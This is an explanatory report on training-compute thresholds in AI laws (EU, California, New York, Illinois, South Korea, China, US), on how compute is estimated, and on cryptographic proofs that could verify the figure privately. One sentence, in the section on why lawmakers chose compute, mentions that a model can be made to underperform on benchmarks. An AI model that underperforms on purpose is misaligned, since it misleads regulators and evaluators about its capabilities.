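# Reporting AI training compute to regulators, and proving the figure without revealing the model's design

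## What training compute is and why regulators ask for it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Several governments now use this total to decide which AI models need special oversight. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in California's frontier AI law. In some cases, the developer must also report the total.

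A regulator who receives a training compute figure mostly has to take it on trust, because checking it properly would mean examining records that developers guard closely. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a cryptographic audit that would prove facts about a training run while keeping the model's design private. Whether such an audit could satisfy the reporting rules depends on what the rules require, how people count compute, and what a proof can hide.

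The legal thresholds count the total number of operations used in training. The unit causes some confusion because engineers also write "FLOPS" for operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI laws from the Washington think tank CSIS, spells the term out as operations per second.

### From model size to operations

A language model is a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start at random values. The developer feeds in text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model predicts each next token, and after every batch of predictions the training software adjusts the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. This long first stage is called pre-training. Post-training follows, using smaller sets of chosen examples and reinforcement learning,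 in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards good results.

The parameters are arranged in layers, which process the text one after another. Between layers, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. The number of layers, the width and the contents of each layer make up most of what engineers call the architecture. Two models with the same number of parameters can have quite different architectures, since one may have many narrow layers and the other fewer, wider ones.

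A dense model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a small part of the network. Kimi K2, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, has roughly a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them on any one token.

By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A small dense model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, some 300,000 times as much. A mixture-of-experts model that also has 1 billion parameters but uses only 100 million of them per token takes 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP on the same text, a tenth as much as the dense model. Because the total depends on the architecture, anyone who wants to check the total has to account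 for the architecture.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Regulators ask for training compute in large part because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A developer planning a big run has booked the chips and knows roughly how long it will use them. Benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, need a finished model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, adds that benchmark scores shift with the wording of the prompt and that a developer can arrange for a model to underperform.

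Compute is also a single number, so a threshold gives companies a clear line. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, argue against the metric in *Beyond FLOPs* but accept this advantage. They think a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold exempts most small developers. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that training with 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million.

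Training compute matters to regulators largely because it is connected with what models can do. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models in which larger training runs tend to have lower prediction error. They also note that training compute grew by eight orders of magnitude in a decade that brought large advances in language models. The research group Epoch AI calls compute a useful proxy for capability. But the connection is looser than the plot suggests, because compute predicts a model's average performance across many tasks fairly well but its performance on any one task badly. A regulator worried about cyberattacks may care more about that one task than about the average.

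### The link is weakening

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, such as cleaner data, new architectures, and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn mention Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth of the tokens. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed many models and benchmarks on one numerical scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that pace, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and under 3 × 10^24 in two, which is well below the EU's threshold.

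On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, adds that McCandlish credited much of the recent gain to better algorithms and warned that a 10^26 threshold alone can miss capable models. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post about the same figures, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

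Computation after training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A developer can get more out of a smaller model by letting the finished model reason for longer, or by generating many answers and keeping the best one, and none of this computation counts toward the training total. Post-training does count, but it can improve a model by more than its share of the compute would suggest. About 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went to post-training. Erben and colleagues judge the resulting improvement in reasoning disproportionately large, though they caution that one model may not be typical.

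Defenders of thresholds accept most of this. They treat compute as an easy first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) advises regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other metrics. The EU does some of this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact, and a provider above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. If the threshold misses a model that deserves scrutiny, the harm is smaller under such rules than where the threshold is the only way to bring a model under regulation. CSIS lists direct designation of smaller models among the differences between the EU rules and US state bills.

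The filter argument doesn't settle where the threshold should be, and informed people disagree. In 2025 Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower figure would take in too many older models for a regulator to examine. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Anthropic had accepted 10^26 as a starting point in California, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. Part of this disagreement is about purpose. A regulator who wants to cover only the largest runs of each year has to keep raising the threshold as runs grow, while one who wants to cover every model above a fixed level of ability has to lower it as algorithms improve.

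Thresholds also create an incentive problem. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn expect that some developers would stop training just short of a threshold, producing models that make more errors than fully trained ones. That seems plausible for a company near the threshold, but less so for one competing at the frontier.

The 2026 figures seriously weaken the case that a 10^26 threshold catches every frontier model. They weaken the case for using compute as a filter less, partly because the alternatives also have gaps. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers limits based on pretraining loss, a model's prediction error on raw text. That measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which a compute total can include.

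### A trigger or a figure

Lawmakers can set a compute threshold above which a model's developer takes on duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The developer has to know whether its model exceeds the threshold, but nobody else strictly needs the figure. Lawmakers can also require the figure itself, as the EU does in the technical documentation that providers must keep and hand over on request.

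Proving that a model stays under a compute threshold is different from proving its exact training compute. In this report, the trainer is the developer who must prove a claim, and the auditor is the party who checks it. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the trainer only has to prove that the model used less than that. Runs of 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP would both pass, and the auditor need not learn which took place. If the law requires the figure itself, the trainer must disclose it and prove that it is correct.

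Most objections to compute concern its use as a threshold that triggers regulation. Even if a threshold no longer tracked capability at all, accurate compute figures would still let a regulator see how fast training runs are growing and to what extent better algorithms are replacing extra chips.

### The trouble with self-reporting

A regulator with only public estimates of training compute could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, cited roughly 10^27 FLOP for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later McCandlish put most of the year's Claude models below a tenth of that figure and said that people outside the company had generally overestimated their compute. The two statements cover different sets of models, so they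 do not directly contradict each other.

Erben and colleagues suggest that providers calculate the total twice, once from the chips and hours used and once from the model's size and data, so that the regulator can compare the results. Honest calculations can differ by a factor of two, so a modest gap is not evidence of misreporting. A larger weakness is that the developer supplies the inputs to both calculations, so a company that falsified them consistently would pass. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect fraud. Companies have a reason to underreport, because a lower figure lets them avoid the duties that come with a larger model. To check the figure directly, the regulator or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, no technical means of checking such claims currently exists, and enforcement relies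 on what trainers report about themselves.

The trainer could prove its compute figure by opening its records, but those records include the architecture, the amount of data and the details of the training procedure, all of which competitors would like to have. Much of this may qualify as a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Laboratories usually withhold even the total compute for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing what it did would hurt Anthropic competitively.

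### Commitments, Merkle roots and zero-knowledge proofs

The simplest cryptographic tool for a trainer and an auditor who do not trust each other is the commitment. It works like sealing a prediction of a football result in an envelope and giving it to a friend before kick-off. The friend cannot read the prediction, and the writer can no longer change it. A digital commitment does the same with a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Finding a second file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. If the secret is easy to guess, such as a layer count between 20 and 200, the trainer mixes in a long random number before hashing, so that the auditor cannot find the secret by computing the fingerprint of every likely answer and looking for a match.

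A Merkle root lets a developer commit to all the values from a training run and later reveal one without revealing the rest, which a single sealed envelope can't do. Imagine a shop with 1,024 receipts. It takes the fingerprint of each receipt, joins the fingerprints in pairs, takes the fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until one fingerprint remains, which is the Merkle root. If a tax inspector who holds the root asks for receipt number 700, the shop hands over that receipt and the ten fingerprints needed to get from it to the root. The inspector repeats ten short calculations and checks that the result matches the root, without seeing the other 1,023 receipts. With a billion values, the check takes only about thirty steps.

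Auditors can use this by collecting the fingerprints during the run, then picking items at random afterwards. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal posted on LessWrong, follows that pattern. The party under inspection keeps its records and hands over only signed hashes. The inspector can later demand that a random selection of the records go into a secure environment, which releases an answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. In this version, somebody's machine still has to read the selected records.

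A zero-knowledge proof removes that step. The usual illustration involves two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who believes they are identical. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks whether they changed places. Anyone who can see the colours will answer correctly every time. Someone who is guessing has a one in two chance of being right in each round, and about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, the friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

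*zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on such proofs for language models, defines the guarantee formally: the proof reveals nothing about the secret input except that the statement is true. This protects only what the designers treat as secret. In *zkLLMPoT* the weights are secret, but the architecture is part of the public statement, so every auditor sees it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also keep the architecture secret. The trainer writes it into a private description of one training step, called the training specification, and the auditor receives only the fingerprint.

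A commitment shows that records have not changed since the trainer sealed them, but it does not guarantee that they were ever true. A trainer can seal records of a run that never happened, or of one much smaller than the real one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want an independent network tap in the data centre, a device on the cables between the training machines that records fingerprints of the traffic. The trainer's commitments would then have to agree with records the trainer did not write.

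## Establishing what must be reported, and to whom

A proof about training compute helps a developer comply only with laws that require it to establish something about training compute, and few laws do. The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of one that requires developers to report their training compute figure to the authorities. California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers their laws cover, but require other things of those developers.

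### Notifying the European Commission

The AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and calls them providers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets their duties. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will enforce the Act based on the guidelines.

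Two compute thresholds apply. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute. This test is only indicative, so a model that took 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

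Passing 10^25 FLOP also obliges the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the notice is due then, before there is a run whose compute the provider could prove. If the estimate is below it, the provider must keep tracking compute use for as long as it develops the model. A model planned at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could pass the threshold months after release because of further reinforcement learning, and the duty to notify would arise at that point.

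In the notice, the provider gives the amount of compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how it arrived at the estimate, including any approximations. But the Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30%, so a reported 2.3 × 10^25 could stand for anything from about 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25. Because of the same tolerance, a provider with an honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, has nothing to notify, although the true total might be 1.1 × 10^25.

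A provider that contests the presumption of systemic risk does so in its notice, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the case. The provider bears the burden of proof and must use benchmark results or forecasts to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It can't rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still has the risks they address. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to send any other information relevant to capability, including the architecture, the number of parameters, the number of training examples and the training techniques. A company that wants to keep its design private therefore has a reason not to contest the presumption.

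If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as one with systemic risk and fine the provider. It can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the number of users.

The Commission also applies a compute test to companies that modify other developers' models. A modifier counts as a provider in its own right if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the modifier can't know that total because the original developer keeps it secret, as is often the case, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

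### Annex XI and the documentation form

The two-week notice covers only models above 10^25 FLOP. The duty to keep technical documentation for the authorities also applies to general-purpose models below that threshold. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty under certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Annex XI of the Act requires the documentation to include the architecture and number of parameters, the design of the training process and the reasons for the main choices, the training data, the computational resources used for training, the training time and the energy consumption. Providers of models with systemic risk must also include their evaluation results and describe their adversarial testing. The annex gives the number of floating-point operations as an example of how to state the computational resources, but it does not specify how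 precise that number or how detailed the description of the architecture must be. Its wording does not rule out a request for the layer count.

The more exact rules are in the *Model Documentation Form*, part of the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show by other means that they meet the Act's requirements. The Commission has warned that these providers may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

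A developer fills in the whole form but may never have to send all of it to any of its three possible readers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the most precise information. National authorities must ask through the AI Office, and they receive some items in less precise form. Downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products, receive their portion from the developer without having to ask. Requests from the authorities must state a legal basis and a purpose, and may cover only the items strictly necessary for the task at hand.

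These are the rows that bear on compute and architecture:

| Row of the form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | General description, about 20 words | Same | Same |
| Design specifications of the model | General description, about 100 words | Same | Nothing |
| Total parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
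| Training process | General description, about 400 words | Same | Nothing |
| Reasons for key design choices in training | About 200 words | Same | Nothing |
| Size of the training, testing and validation data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Calendar days and hardware days, at least one significant figure | One of four ranges | Nothing |
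| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| How the provider measured compute | Description | Same | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | At least two significant figures, in megawatt-hours | Same | Nothing |
| Compute used for a sample task after training | At least two significant figures | Same | Nothing |

The remaining rows identify the model and its release dates, any earlier model it builds on, its licence and permitted uses, the kinds of input and output it handles, and how people can obtain it. Several rows describe the data. All three readers learn its type, the broad categories it came from and how the provider cleaned it. Only the authorities learn how the provider obtained the data, what it covers, and how the provider checked for unsuitable sources and bias.

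Llama 3.1 illustrates how much the reported detail varies by recipient. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the model's figures are public. The AI Office would receive 405 billion parameters, about 1.6 × 10^13 training tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A national authority would see the box for 100 to 500 billion parameters ticked, a data size of 2 × 10^13 tokens, and compute of 10^25 FLOP. A downstream provider would see the same box ticked and a phrase such as "transformer architecture", but no compute figure.

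"Order of magnitude" is ambiguous. If the provider drops the leading digit, an entry of 10^25 means anything from 1 × 10^25 up to just under 10 × 10^25. If it rounds to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale, the same entry covers roughly 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^25, which includes values on both sides of the legal threshold. Llama 3.1's entry would then be 10^26. A national authority that wants to know which side of the threshold a model falls on would do better to ask the AI Office.

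Some of the other precision levels are also odd. National authorities see energy use to two significant figures but compute only to a power of ten, although energy use depends heavily on compute. The AI Office sees hardware days to as little as one significant figure. An entry of 2 × 10^5 chip-days could mean anything from 1.5 × 10^5 to 2.5 × 10^5, so an official who used it to check the compute figure would face an uncertainty of ±25% before considering how efficiently the chips ran.

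The form requires very little information about the architecture. It has no row for the number of layers, the width, the number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model, or the number of parameters such a model uses on each token. Kimi K2's developer would therefore have to state the total of about a trillion parameters, but not the 32 billion used on each token. A provider might reveal some of these details in the 100-word description of the design or in the account of how it measured compute, though a provider that worked from chip hours could write that account without them.

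The EU's reporting form, then, is mostly compatible with keeping a model's architecture private. The conflict starts when officials want to check the compute figure.

### Powers and fines since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

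Beyond the form, Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can fine a provider just for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the Commission doubted a compute figure, it could therefore legally demand the records behind it. It must keep what it obtains confidential, but it can still see the model's architecture.

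The Commission describes its approach as collaborative and staged. It encourages informal contact with the AI Office during training and expects providers of models with systemic risk to report proactively. A developer might therefore discuss a disputed figure with officials long before receiving a formal demand, and that would be the natural time to offer a proof instead of records.

Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so full documentation for some well-known models may not exist yet. Providers that were already training or planning a model with systemic risk in August 2025 got no such extension for the notice, which the Commission expected within two weeks of 2 August.

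The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and can add benchmarks or other indicators. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold tenfold, but the figure in the Act is still 10^25. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly concerned the timetable for high-risk AI systems and did not change the compute threshold.

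### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, 2025). According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other modifications. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts training one and intends to use that much compute, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer whose group had annual revenue above $500 million is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

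Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it releases a frontier model. The report gives the developer's website and a contact method, the release date, the languages and output types the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. They also publish the framework and review it every year.

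Developers report some information to the state but not to the public. Large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

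These items don't include the compute figure, the number of parameters or the architecture. In California, training compute determines only whether the law applies, and the developer makes that determination itself. A developer that puts its model at 9 × 10^25 operations doesn't have to report that estimate or explain its calculation. If the estimate was wrong, the state would have to find out some other way. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a false compute figure is not obviously one. The more likely violation would be the missing transparency report, for which *California SB 53* (2025) allows the state's attorney general alone to seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

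The compute threshold applies to each model as well as to each company. A developer with a single model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, but the transparency report covers only its frontier models. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as McCandlish disclosed, the law requires no transparency report for those models, however capable they are. Anthropic may publish the same information anyway.

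In the findings at the start of the act, the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. The act also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to pass any change.

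### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely resembles the California law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined large developers by how much they spent on compute, and it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to replace much of the text. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. Commentary from 2025 often describes rules that are not in the final act.

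The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the definition in force. It has the same threshold as California, more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and the same $500 million revenue test for large developers. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

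The transparency report has the same contents as California's, which do not include compute. Incident reports are due within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Large developers send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another schedule they agree with the state. The recipient is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT).

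New York goes further than California by requiring large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the code that governs the statement, requires the company's names and addresses, its significant owners and three contact people. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes or the model passes to a new owner. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to register. DIGIT publishes the list of registered developers, so the public can tell that each company on it has, or is training, at least one model above 10^26 operations. The company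 doesn't have to reveal which model, or by how much it exceeds the threshold.

DIGIT could ask for more information without new legislation. The disclosure statement must contain whatever information DIGIT requires, and a separate section of the law lets it consider extra reporting requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. A compute figure would plausibly qualify. This rulemaking power is probably the easiest route in current state law for anyone who wants to propose a private audit of training compute in the United States.

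The penalties would need attention, though. Chip Dispatch links the registration deadline with fines of $1 million and $3 million, but in the act those are the maximum fines for a first and a subsequent violation when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The penalty for not registering, or for leaving false information in the statement, is $1,000 a day. If DIGIT added a question about compute, a false answer could therefore cost about $365,000 a year, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. The attorney general might also treat a false statement as a failure to transmit a compliant document, which would allow the larger fines. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes'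 *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the date set by the amending act and now shown in the state's official code. Two published accounts give other dates. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026), from a legal database, marks the text as effective on 19 March 2026. That date follows from the original act, which was to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law on 19 December 2025, but the amending act replaced that clause. Kilpatrick Townsend's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a law firm's client alert, gives 1 July 2027, which has no basis in either version.

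Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, after the original effective date of 19 March. On a literal reading, the old version was in force between those dates, though this has no practical importance now.

### Illinois

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say the governor signed it on 6 July, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 7 July. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows the California and New York laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a transparency report that covers release dates, languages, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, much as in the other two states. The maximum penalties match New York's, at $1 million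 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The new element is a yearly audit. From 1 January 2028, large developers must pay an independent third party to check whether they comply with their safety obligations. The audit does not check training compute as such, but it gives a private auditor a legal role that does not exist in California or New York. An auditor who has to decide whether a company treated the right models as frontier models would need some evidence of their compute, which could be the company's records or, in principle, a proof.

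### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, places safety duties on operators of AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a threshold set by decree. The enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how serious its risks are, so compute alone does not bring a system under these duties. Operators must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life, set up a process for dealing with safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act does not list the compute figure among those results. The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to correct them, but the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The fine for ignoring an order is at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000,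 which gives a developer little financial reason to pay for an elaborate proof.

China's reporting duties depend on the service a company offers, not the size of its training run. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the cyberspace authorities. During an inspection, officials can ask the company to explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how the algorithm works. The measures do not mention parameter counts or training compute. However, the authorities decide what the application must contain and may ask for more than the published rules list. A request to explain how the algorithm works could also require the company to reveal the model's architecture, which would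 leave little for a private audit to protect from the state.

### The US federal government

The United States came close to a national reporting rule in 2024. In Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, President Joe Biden told companies to report to the federal government if they were developing or planned to develop a model that used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their training activities and security measures, state who owned the model weights and how the weights were protected, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

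The one measure of computing power that the order required was the capacity of large computing clusters, whose owners had to report the clusters' locations and total computing power. The requirement covered clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second and met certain networking conditions. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Officials could use a cluster's capacity to work out the largest run it could have completed in a given time, but not what its owner had actually trained on it.

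In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule under which companies would report each quarter on training runs above the threshold that were under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send them questions. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had adopted the rule. California and New York now both use the order's threshold of 10^26 operations and, like the order, count integer as well as floating-point operations.

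No federal law has replaced the order. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press report from late October, describes Congress as doing little to regulate AI, while Trump has warned the states against regulating it themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require far more than the state laws. Its threshold is also 10^26 operations. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy, on request, materials that could include their code, training data, model weights and details of the architecture, or face penalties of at least $1 million a day. A proof that hid the architecture would be of little use under such a law unless the department agreed to accept it in place of those materials.

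The 10^25 threshold that David Sacks criticised in November 2026 is also only a proposal. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### The duties compared

The table sets out the items that matter most for an audit of training compute.

| Regime | Item | Recipient | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notice within two weeks | Training compute and method of estimation | European Commission | Two significant figures, accurate to within 30% |
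| EU documentation form, on request | Training compute | AI Office | At least two significant figures |
| EU documentation form, on request | Training compute | National authorities | Order of magnitude |
| EU documentation form | Architecture | AI Office and national authorities on request; downstream providers without one | General description, no layer count |
| EU documentation form | Total parameters | Downstream providers | One of eight ranges |
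| California SB 53 | Transparency report and risk summaries | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Compute is a trigger only (10^26) |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Transparency report, risk summaries and registration | Public; DIGIT | Compute is a trigger only (10^26); DIGIT could ask for more |
| Illinois act, from 1 January 2027 | Transparency report; yearly audit from 2028 | Public; independent auditor | No compute figure in the transparency report |
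| South Korea AI Basic Act | Results of risk management | Ministry of Science and ICT | Compute is part of the trigger (10^26) |
| China's Interim Measures | Size and type of training data, workings of the algorithm | Cyberspace authorities and other inspectors | None set; no compute threshold |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked 2025 | Training activities, weights and test results; capacity of large clusters | Federal government | Compute was a trigger for models (10^26); total capacity for clusters |

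## Counting the compute of a training run

A provider can estimate its training compute from the chips it used and how long they ran, or from the size of the model and the amount of text it processed. The European Commission describes both methods, each a short multiplication, in an annex to its guidelines. Deciding which computations to count is harder, and for a model near a threshold, that decision can matter more than the arithmetic.

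### The two formulas

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, and H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second. U is the utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips reached. According to Erben and colleagues, utilisation for language models is usually 20% to 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If the number of chips changed during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period and adds the results.

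The architecture method multiplies the number of training passes by the number of operations in each pass. For large dense language models this comes to roughly

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. When the model reads a token, the chip multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Working back from the prediction error takes about four more: two to pass the error to the previous layer and two to calculate how the parameter itself should change. If a developer freezes some parameters during fine-tuning, each of those needs only four operations per token, because the software skips the last step.

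D counts a token each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trains on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion and the total is about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. A provider that used the size of the data set for D would get 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP and wrongly place the model below the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models.

The formula also leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with earlier ones. This compute grows with the length of the text. A footnote in the guidelines allows the shortcut when the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the context length, which is true of practically every language model. The footnote probably should refer to the model's width instead of its number of parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so attention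 adds about 4% to the compute at a context length of 8,000 tokens and about two thirds at 131,000. Meta used such long texts for only about 5% of the training, and Erben and colleagues' detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, 7% more than the simple formula. For a model trained mainly on long texts, an accurate count would require the width, which a developer may want to keep private.

### Llama 3.1 counted both ways

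Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Llama 3.1*, a page of technical notes. The architecture method gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

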